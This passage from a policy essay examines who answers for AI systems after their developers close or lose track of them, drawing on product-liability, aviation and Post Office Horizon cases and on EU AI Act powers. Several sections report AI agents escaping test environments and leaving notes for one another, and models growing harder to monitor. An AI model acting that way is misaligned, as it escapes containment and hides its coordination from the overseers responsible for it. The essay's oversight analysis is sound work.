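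In May 2025 the judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest of the case go ahead, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Google could face the claim that it was a "component part manufacturer" because Garcia alleged that the model was first built at Google and that Google had helped integrate its technology into the app. The founders also stayed in the case. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, attributed this to their personal involvement in the product. Google told Law360 that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate".

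The claim against Google was about what it had contributed before the death, and didn't depend on its hiring the founders afterwards. Hiring a startup's builders therefore doesn't necessarily make a company responsible for the startup's liabilities, but a company that helped build the product may still be sued.

No court decided which of the defendants was responsible. In January 2026 they agreed in principle to settle (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). ABC 17 News reported that the agreement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, and that they also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available, it said. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit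 linked to teen suicide*).

Between the ruling and the settlement, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A company can evidently take drastic corrective action without its founders, but barring a group of users doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Making the conversations safe for a 14-year-old would have been much harder.

### Bankruptcy, and what the new General Motors owed

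When a company goes bankrupt, someone sells what it owns to pay its creditors. A buyer will pay more if it doesn't take on old claims, so American bankruptcy courts can approve a sale "free and clear" of them. General Motors used such a sale in July 2009 to move its best assets to a new company backed by the US government. The new company still accepted some obligations, including the federal duty to recall defective cars that the old one had made, so it had to carry out the ignition switch recall in 2014.

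The recall didn't settle who would compensate people for earlier harm. Drivers and families sued the new company over crashes before the sale, and owners sued because their cars had lost value. In 2015 a bankruptcy judge ruled that the 2009 sale blocked many of these claims. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned much of that ruling in July 2016 (*In re Motors Liquidation Company*). It held that the old GM knew or should have known about the defect and had not told the owners. The court reasoned that the sale could not block the owners' claims because they had never had a fair chance to object to it.

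The court decided only that these people could try to make the new GM pay, not that it had to pay them. It also did not accept that a company could be ignorant of a defect because the evidence was spread among its committees. The old GM knew at least that some cars stalled and some airbags had failed, and it could have disclosed that much.

If courts treat a failed AI developer as they treated the old GM, the buyer could become responsible for a safety finding that was hidden before a bankruptcy sale. That would give the buyer a good reason to ask for every open finding before it pays, and the sellers a reason to search the files. However, the old GM could have written to car owners, because American carmakers have to keep records of them. An AI developer can write to its account holders, but not to everyone its model might harm. Most of the people in Grok's sexualised images would not have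 been on any customer list.

The ruling also concerned compensation. The new GM had to repair the switches because federal law requires carmakers to recall defective cars and, as the buyer, it had accepted that duty. The United States has no general recall law for AI models, so a buyer of a bankrupt developer's model weights could leave a known flaw in place unless a contract, a state law or the fear of a lawsuit stopped it.

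### The patients who kept the implants

Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave some blind people a limited form of artificial vision. More than 350 people had the implant, which they used with camera glasses connected to a small processor. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that the company had stopped making the device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly went out of business. Jeroen Perk, a Dutch user, had to find a replacement without the company's help when his processor broke in 2020. Second Sight merged with a developer of drug implants in 2022.

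Second Sight existed throughout, so regulators and patients still had a duty holder to write to. But it no longer had the engineers, spare parts or money to do much for them, so a rule that only assigned responsibility would not have helped Perk.

Unlike the implant, an AI model on its developer's servers would stop working for every customer at once when the developer stopped paying for the computers. The shutdown would end the danger from the model itself, but it could cause harm in a hospital that relied on the model and had no other way to do the work. A model installed on the hospital's own computers is more like the implant, because it would keep running, with all its flaws, long after anyone was available to correct them.

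### Who keeps a closed company's documents

Article 18(2) of the EU AI Act requires each member state to decide how the documents for a high-risk AI system will remain available if the provider, or its representative in that country, goes bankrupt or closes before the required ten years are up (EU AI Act, *Article 18* page).

A member state could require the administrator of a bankrupt company to deposit the files with a public authority, or pay an archive to keep them. The arrangement may depend on which of the 27 member states the company was in. The rule covers technical documentation, quality management records, certificates and similar papers, but not the system itself, so an authority might be able to read how the provider tested a system but have no copy on which to repeat the test.

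Member states' obligation under Article 18(2) also doesn't apply yet. It starts on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 18 of the EU AI Act doesn't cover general-purpose models, but many of their developers are outside the EU and need an authorised representative inside it. Under Article 54, the representative must check that the developer has prepared the required documents and keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office can contact the representative instead of the developer. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that providers of high-risk systems from outside the EU also need a representative, and Article 22 gives those representatives much the same duties.

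If an American developer closed, its representative in Dublin might have the only documents a European regulator could get. But the representative couldn't change the model, and probably couldn't explain anything that wasn't in those documents. It must resign, and tell the AI Office why, if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act. A developer that is running out of money may well stop meeting its obligations, so its representative could have to resign just before the developer closes. Article 54 has no rule on who keeps the documents after that.

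A European developer of general-purpose models doesn't need a representative, so if it closes, Article 54 doesn't require anyone to have kept a copy of its technical documentation. If it made one of the most capable models and signed the Code, the AI Office should at least have its Model Report. The simplest improvement would be to extend Article 18(2) to general-purpose models, and to require developers to deposit a copy of the few models whose failure could do the most harm.

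### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer can change or turn off a hosted model for everyone because the model stays on the developer's computers. When it releases the weights, people can run the model on their own machines without an internet connection. Nothing links those copies to the developer, so it cannot send their users a correction or disable the model.

The developer can delete the model file from the website where it was published, issue a warning and release a better version. This will stop some people from downloading the faulty one. By then, others may have posted copies elsewhere, compressed the model to fit smaller computers or built new models from it, all of which a free licence permits. The developer usually doesn't know everyone who has a copy. Downloaded copies also lack any safeguards that ran on the developer's servers, and users can train away the refusals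 built into the model.

The AI Act defines recalling a system as taking any measure "aiming to" get it back, take it out of service or disable it, and withdrawing a system as taking any measure aiming to stop its further supply. A provider could arguably meet these definitions by making a serious attempt, even if thousands of copies stayed in use. The law can hardly demand more, but an open model that its developer has "withdrawn" may be as easy to find as before.

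The developer is still the provider. If it publishes the model on another company's site, the European Commission treats the developer, not the site's owner, as the provider. For a model made by a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. This could be awkward if the coordinator is a university whose research project ended three years ago and everyone who worked on it has left.

Developers of free, open-source models also have fewer duties to keep records. Unless the model is one of the most capable, they don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or the companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. They must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The justification is that the public can already see the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use. But these don't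 show why the developer chose a safeguard or which tests the model failed, so an outsider who took over the model would lack that information.

Only open release lets anyone with the skill examine a model, test it and repair their own copy after the developer closes. Something similar could have helped Second Sight's patients. A volunteer can take over an open model, as developers have taken over abandoned software, and publish a corrected version, though each user then has to hear about it and choose to install it. For a modest model in a hospital, this may be safer than depending on one company, but it is much worse for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the person most likely to misuse the old version has no reason to replace it.

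### After the system is switched off

Withdrawing a system stops it from making new mistakes, but somebody still has to deal with the old ones. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) illustrates this with a Dutch case. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims, with dual nationality as a risk factor. By Frimpong's account, the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt, and youth protection services took more than 1,600 children from their homes.

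The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The algorithm was one cause of the scandal, but officials also applied very strict rules that could require a family to repay a whole year's benefit over a small error. Turning off the algorithm could not have undone those decisions, and a family wrongly marked as a fraud risk might still have had that label in its file.

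Frimpong wants organisations to follow a set procedure when they withdraw an AI system. They would keep the system's outputs and a log of the decisions that followed from them, look for classifications the system left in other records, and continue to let people challenge past decisions. They would also name an officer responsible for putting right the remaining harm. His test for this last step is whether the organisation can name that person today.

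He has not tested the procedure and doubts that many organisations would adopt it voluntarily. Those with something to hide would be writing down the evidence most likely to be used against them, while competitors who kept quiet would not face that risk. He thinks it would work only if regulators or large customers insisted on it and people who reported failures honestly had some legal protection.

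The Dutch case suggests that naming a responsible officer is not enough. The tax authority never closed and the state had acknowledged the victims, yet most of them were still waiting for compensation. The officer would also need staff, money and the power to reverse decisions. The duty should attach to a permanent post, because compensation can take longer than one person stays in a job. If a private supplier had run the algorithm and then gone bankrupt, it could not have appointed an officer, so the public body that bought the system would have had to name one from its own staff. That body would also have wanted copies of the supplier's decision logs before the supplier closed.

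## How regulators come to depend on the developer's explanation

When a developer closes, regulators lose the people who could explain its system. While the developer is in business, regulators can ask it questions, but they still need to be able to judge the answers. They can lose that ability gradually, even if everyone involved is honest.

### How the dependence builds up

The developer starts with nearly all the evidence, including the model, the training records, the test results and the people who ran the tests. According to the European Commission, the developer also writes the technical documentation under the AI Act and gives it to the AI Office on request. A regulator can't ask for a test result it doesn't know exists, so if the developer has misread one, nobody else is likely to notice.

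The developer then has to choose what to send, because no regulator could read everything. Suppose a regulator asks the maker of Larch, the fictional chatbot that confused pounds with kilograms, how often the chatbot makes mistakes about medicines. The safety team found 46 wrong doses in 200 answers about children's paracetamol (23%). If the company also asked 1,800 questions about other medicines and found no mistakes, it could truthfully report 46 errors in 2,000 answers, or 2.3%. An official who sees only the 2.3% figure will think the model is nearly always right, and will have to read the answers to see that parents shouldn't rely on it for children's paracetamol doses.

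A regulator that is short of staff may let the developer's own employees do some of the checking. This hides more from the regulator, because the employees send back only a conclusion, such as "complies", and the evidence stays at the company. To find a mistake, an official would have to redo the checking, which would take up the time that delegation was meant to save.

Meanwhile the regulator's specialists leave. The official who would have asked which 46 answers were wrong may take a better-paid job, possibly with the developer. Her successor gets the same summary and has no reason to think anything is missing. Those who stay get less practice at reaching their own conclusions, so their tacit knowledge fades. The regulator then has fewer people who can check anything, so it delegates more.

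### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA asked specialists from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to examine how it had certified the flight controls. Their report was the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

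The review concentrated on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. Because it didn't compare several sensors and follow the majority, one faulty reading could trigger it unnecessarily. Preliminary evidence suggested that both crashes involved the sensor system and MCAS.

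American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Boeing had about 1,500 people in the organisation that did this work, and the FAA office that supervised them had 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and six of those were senior. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme, and some of them were new to the job.

At first the FAA let Boeing's organisation accept about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX, and it delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, but later delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have made the design safer.

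Boeing's procedures also made it hard for engineers to raise doubts with the FAA. An engineer checking work on the FAA's behalf first had to try to resolve any difficulty within the company. She could contact the FAA directly only to better understand one of its documented methods, and then had to give the company a summary of the conversation. The team found signs that these engineers were under undue pressure.

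### How the description fell behind the design

Boeing designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns. During flight tests, the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, so Boeing extended the software to low speeds but did not adequately update the safety analysis.

| Version of the requirements | What it covered | Safety analysis the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High speeds only | Boeing analysed what would happen if parts failed |
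| Revision D | Low speeds as well | None |
| Revision E | The version the FAA certified | None |

Boeing stopped at Revision C because it considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the analysis when it added low speeds. It also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, since the pilots would restore the aircraft's balance after each.

This conclusion depended on how fast pilots react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, and Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved by just over one degree. This mistaken assumption came from the FAA's own guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The guidance allows one second to notice a fault and three to react. The reviewers found no studies behind these figures, while a NASA study had found that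 airline pilots took substantially longer, even with events they expected.

### What the FAA's engineers did not know

The FAA had heard of MCAS, but Boeing had spread the information over many documents and briefings for groups that had little contact with one another. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The certification plans never mentioned that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

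The draft pilot manual also no longer described MCAS, so the FAA group that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the software and could not judge whether pilots had to learn about it.

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. They blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's announcement. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) adds that they listed a "culture of concealment" among the main causes. The technical reviewers, by contrast, described fragmented documents and poor communication, and did not accuse anyone of hiding anything. An FAA engineer in 2016 would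 have had trouble telling concealment from poor communication, since the low-speed extension was missing from her papers either way.

In 2021 prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, with fraud. They alleged that he had learned of the extension to low speeds and kept it from the FAA's training group. His lawyers said that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed. A jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022. The acquittal left open whose job it had been to tell the FAA, another instance of the problem of many hands.

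An AI regulator in Europe is in a weaker position than the FAA was. Boeing could not deliver the MAX to airlines until the FAA had certified it, so the FAA had to review something first. A developer can release a general-purpose model without the AI Office's approval, and the law makes the developer responsible for assessing the risks from the start. A developer can also change a model far more often than Boeing revised MCAS, so the developer's description has more chances to become outdated.

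### Horizon, and the engineer who explained it in court

Courts can depend on a supplier's explanation too. Fujitsu supplied Britain's Post Office with an accounting system called Horizon. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often held the sub-postmaster who ran it responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 sub-postmasters based on faulty Horizon data, according to the BBC.

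Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, devoted the first volume of his final report to the harm people suffered and their compensation. In its *Introduction*, he found that faults in Horizon had produced illusory gains and losses, and that a number of Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew this. He had begun the inquiry by assuming that the version of Horizon introduced in 2017 was better, but he warned that this might not be entirely right and left the details to a later volume.

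Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, helped build Horizon and then defended it in court as an expert witness, according to the BBC's *What we learned from IT expert at Post Office inquiry*. He gave evidence against Seema Misra, among others, a sub-postmistress who went to prison in 2010. Law Gazette reports that her conviction was based on his oral evidence.

Misra's side had its own expert, Charles McLachlan. His report set out his qualifications, the documents he had seen, what he had and hadn't been asked to do, and his overriding duty to the court. Jenkins replied in an ordinary witness statement. According to Post Office Scandal's *Gareth Jenkins*, the inquiry's barrister asked Jenkins why none of his statements in the case mentioned faults in Horizon, and he said he hadn't thought he needed to.

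Jenkins told the inquiry that he had felt like part of the prosecution team because the Post Office treated him that way. According to the BBC, his defence was that he didn't understand an expert witness's duties, never knowingly gave one side of the story and didn't know the scale of the problems. Post Office Scandal's *Gareth Jenkins Day 2* reports that he had read a letter setting out those duties but said he didn't remember it. His lawyers' *Closing Submissions on Behalf of Gareth Jenkins* (2024) put his conduct in the context of wider failures by the prosecutors. That seems fair up to a point, since a prosecutor who calls a supplier's engineer as an expert should make sure he knows what an expert has to disclose.

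Horizon's builder was still there and willing to explain the system, but nobody else in the courtroom knew enough to notice what he left out. English law at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

Years later the problem was found by an outsider, Charles Cipione, who had the records and the time to read them. He was the technical expert for the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), where a barrister went through his analysis of some 57,000 fault records at a hearing. This early problem had caught Cipione's attention because it concerned "accounting integrity", a fundamental requirement of the system, and was among the last of its kind to be closed. In January 2000 the supplier had written that the Post Office would agree, "if pressed", that this problem and five others were closed or could not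 be taken further.

An AI regulator would learn less from such an archive. A branch's accounts have a correct total, and an engineer can trace a wrong total to a line of code. A log of a chatbot's bad answers shows what went wrong and how often, but it seldom shows the cause.

### The European Commission starts asking

Until August 2026, the European Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the situation in May 2026. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic had met Commission officials four or five times about its Mythos model, but the officials still couldn't say whether they would get access to it.

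The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. It can now demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models, and a company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also interview a company's staff (AP, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*), which may be its most useful power while the system's builders still work there.

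The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, to developers of some of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release.

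Lawyers describe the force of these requests differently. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls them legally binding. But *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, who represents such providers, says they were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies must answer, but that the Commission has to send a second request before it can fine a company for not answering. A company that wants to delay can probably gain some weeks. Sending a false answer is riskier, because every request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

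In the autumn the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes from test environments. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that the two companies had to describe every containment breach, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result. Outside scientists on a panel that advises the AI Office contributed some of the questions.

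The Commission can partly check OpenAI's answers. Independent researchers had already found the company's agents on a German wiki and on RubyGems, so if either episode is missing from the company's list, the list is incomplete. Even if both are there, the Commission can't tell whether the company left out an episode that no outsider noticed.

### Access by agreement in London and Washington

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced models, has no legal power to demand access to them, so it relies on agreements with the companies. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 it was the only public authority in Europe that had been able to test Mythos directly. The European Commission was still waiting for access, even though it had a law to rely on.

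Companies may find it easier to share a model with an institute that can't fine them, and the institute's staff can learn a great deal from the access. But a company can refuse access next time, so an institute that depends on invitations may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result just before the company's next launch. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major models before and after release. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and the government renamed it that June. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, the institute's former head of AI safety, to its safety committee. The Foundation can now draw on what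 he learned in government, but the institute can no longer consult him.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, by Stan's count, and AP reported that the Office was adding 38 staff. By comparison, the FAA had 45 people to supervise one manufacturer whose products it had known for decades. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and can draw on the scientific panel, whose 60 members serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel offers knowledge that the Office would struggle to hire, but some members may leave just as they get to know a developer's methods.

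### What each body can check for itself

How much these bodies can verify depends on the kind of claim the developer makes. The table gives four examples.

| Developer's claim | EU AI Office | British and American institutes |
|---|---|---|
| The public version refuses a certain request | Can test this with an ordinary account | Can do the same |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Can demand access and run its own tests | Can test it if the company agrees |
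| The model has escaped from a test only twice | Can demand records, question staff and compare the answer with outside reports | Can compare the answer with outside reports |
| The company removed certain data before training | Can demand documents, but the company wrote them | Can look for hints in the model's behaviour |

Unless the model's weights are public, regulators can check only the first claim without the developer's help, whether voluntary or compelled.

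A regulator may find a legal right to a model hard to use because it needs somewhere to keep the model safe from theft. In May, the Commission gave no details of how it would protect a model. By September, it was building its own secure test environments so that it wouldn't have to rely on the companies' statements alone, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### The case for relying on the developer

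Regulators still have good reason to leave some of the work to the developer. The developer knows its system best, and a regulator that ignored that knowledge would make more mistakes. Most aviation authorities delegate because it gives them expertise they couldn't otherwise get. Even after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays involved. The approach has a very good record overall, with about one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights in the five years before the review.

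Duplicating the expertise would also be very expensive. To match Boeing's 1,500 people, the FAA office would have needed 33 times its staff. An AI regulator would have to hire from the same small group of specialists as the developers, match their pay, and obtain enormous computing power to repeat the training. Hiring safety researchers away from developers would also leave fewer of them at the companies that can fix the models.

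These are good arguments, but aviation earned its trust over decades in which investigators examined each crash, and AI developers have had only a few years. The arguments also assume that someone at the regulator can tell when the developer is wrong. A regulator can manage with far less knowledge than the developer has, but it needs enough to recognize such errors.

### Would the regulator notice a wrong explanation?

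The FAA could have caught some of the mistakes about MCAS without knowing much about aerodynamics. Anyone comparing the documents could have seen that Boeing had analysed Revision C but was asking for approval of Revision E. Catching the mistake about pilots' reactions required a specialist in human behaviour, and the FAA had very few on its certification staff. With one more in the right meeting, the FAA might have asked where the four-second figure came from.

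The court in Misra's trial would have failed the test completely. It heard from a capable defence expert, but he would have needed Fujitsu's fault records to show that Jenkins had left anything out.

OpenAI's response to its agents in July 2026 is a harder test, because the company itself had misunderstood the problem. Some staff treated the crash of Artifactory, the company's software tool, as a security fault. If they had sent the AI Office that explanation on 6 July, it would have been honest, plausible and consistent with the repair. An official could have rejected it only if she knew about the notes that another team had seen the agents leave for one another in May.

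She might have done better to ask what the explanation predicted. If a security fault was the whole problem, agents in the rebuilt system should have gone back to working alone, and someone could have watched them for a few days to check before the tests restarted. Asking this doesn't require her to understand the model, but she has to think of the question and be able to insist on an answer. The question is less useful when the explanation predicts nothing in particular, such as "the training data caused it", and she should probably treat that as a sign that the developer doesn't know either.

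A regulator could test how well its staff can tell mistaken explanations from correct ones. It could take developers' explanations of past incidents whose causes are now known, mix the mistaken ones with the correct ones, and count how many of the mistaken ones its staff identify. If they did no better than chance, the regulator would know that it was accepting developers' explanations on trust. It could repeat the test whenever a specialist left.

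## What a regulator can do when nobody can explain the system

Sometimes a regulator gets no explanation to judge because the company doesn't have one. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, described this problem to journalists in Lisbon in November 2026. Her officials had received reports of AI agents escaping from test environments but still had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), was that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

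A regulator in this position can test the model, look for the people who built it, or bring in outside experts. It can also restrict the model before anyone understands the fault.

### Demanding documents and testing the model

Article 91 of the AI Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. But a company can supply only what it has. If nobody remembers why the old team set a 60% limit on a test of dangerous biology, the company can truthfully say so, and asking again won't produce the reason.

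That answer is still useful to the Commission because, under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate large-scale risks, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

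The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets the rules for these evaluations. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the officials do. Otherwise the company could see the test questions and train the model to pass them. A company that refuses access risks the same fines as one that withholds documents.

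With this access, an official could ask Larch, the fictional chatbot, for children's paracetamol doses several hundred times, with the filter on and then off. She would learn how often it gives a wrong dose and whether the filter works, without anyone having to explain why it confuses pounds with kilograms.

Tests are better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make sure results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that access to a model doesn't reveal the judgements behind a safety claim, such as when to stop testing. She wants a public classification of these choices so that developers would have to disclose them. This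 would help a later regulator only if the developer recorded the choices while the people who made them were still there.

So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent requests about safety in August, and it also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their agents' escapes, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 November, it asked the two companies for more information, including which models had caused the incidents (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

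By late November, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, and campaigners and researchers were urging it to move from asking questions to carrying out evaluations and, if necessary, imposing fines. It may not have enough staff to do this often. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

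Companies may also dispute whether the Act applies, because some lawyers think its exemption for testing before release prevents the Commission from acting on the escapes. But according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The dispute concerns unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

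### Keeping a copy to test

An evaluation also requires that the model still exist. The EU Code's ten-year rule covers descriptions of a model, so a company could keep every document and still delete the weights.

Anthropic voluntarily committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it later used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, some users' attachment to them, and the possibility that the models have interests. The commitment would also help investigate safety findings made after a model is retired. If a hospital reported in 2028 that a model retired in 2026 had given dangerous advice, Anthropic could run the model again to check whether the fault was real and whether newer models share it.

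Storing the weights is not a serious obstacle, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But to test the system the public used, a tester also needs its filters, the developer's hidden instructions, the software that ran the model and the tools it could use. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July 2026, it incidentally wiped the notes its agents had left there, which could not have been recovered from the weights. A commitment to keep released models may also not cover the version that misbehaved, if that version existed only for a few weeks during training.

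A copy of the model held in escrow by an independent party could survive the company's bankruptcy, whereas Anthropic's commitment lasts only as long as Anthropic does. The regulator could also be sure that nobody at the company had altered it since depositing it.

An escrow store holding many companies' most capable models would be an attractive target for thieves. One precaution is to encrypt each model and divide the key among, say, five institutions, so that any three of them can unlock it together. A cheaper arrangement leaves the weights with the company and gives the regulator only a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the regulator can later check that the company has handed over the right model. But a hash can't replace a model that the company has deleted. Escrow therefore seems worth its risks mainly for models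 that hospitals or public services will depend on for years.

### Reaching the people who left

A former engineer may be able to answer in an hour a question that would take testers a month. But she usually has no legal duty to volunteer what she knows, and her confidentiality agreement and trade secret law still bind her. She may have an ethical duty, however. Under the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, members should report signs of risks that might cause harm, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The association can expel members who ignore the code, but engineers don't need its permission to train models.

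Articles 91 and 92 impose duties on the provider and those who represent it. The Commission may be able to interview current staff, as AP reported, but neither article lets it summon someone who has resigned.

Courts and public inquiries can often require a system's former builders to testify. The chair of a British statutory inquiry can order a witness to attend, and the Post Office inquiry questioned Gareth Jenkins after he had retired from Fujitsu. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can demand oral testimony from anyone with relevant information. It has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These powers are much weaker abroad, so a British inquiry can't simply order an engineer in California to appear. Witnesses can also refuse to incriminate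 themselves. Prosecutors charged a former Boeing pilot over the 737 MAX, and although a jury acquitted him, a careful engineer may now want a lawyer before she says anything.

Some former staff would be willing to talk if the law protected them. How much it protects them depends on where they are and whom they tell.

| Law | Does it cover people who have left? | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
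| EU whistleblower directive, which Article 87 of the AI Act applies to breaches of the Act | Yes, expressly | A European court can do little for someone whose old employer sues in California |
| British employment law | Yes, tribunals have applied it to them | The disclosure must concern certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger |
| California's SB 53 | It doesn't mention them | It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
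| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Yes, it covers any individual | It protects confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to American officials or a lawyer, but not reports to Brussels |

The AI Office has a secure inbox for people with a professional connection to a developer. They can stay anonymous while officials send them follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Their answers could provide missing reasons for design decisions as well as evidence of wrongdoing.

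Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report a breach or a danger. A former employee who explains that her team chose a figure of 60% because a few of the questions had leaked is not obviously reporting either. A regulator that wants such explanations should ask the company to release its former staff from confidentiality for its inquiry. A company that refuses has little basis for complaining that nobody can explain the model.

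Agreements not to criticise a former employer can be an even stronger deterrent. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and it released most former employees from the promise. Such a promise would not block a protected report to a regulator under EU or British law, but someone who stands to lose several million dollars might still stay silent rather than test this in court.

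Current staff may be frightened too. Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

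A company could make this easier before anyone leaves by listing in each Model Report the people who made the main safety decisions. Their contracts could also require them to help with safety inquiries, at the company's expense, for two or three years after leaving. The regulator should call them early and bring the documents, because they may not remember their decisions, just as General Motors' engineer couldn't remember authorising a new switch.

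### Bringing in outside examiners

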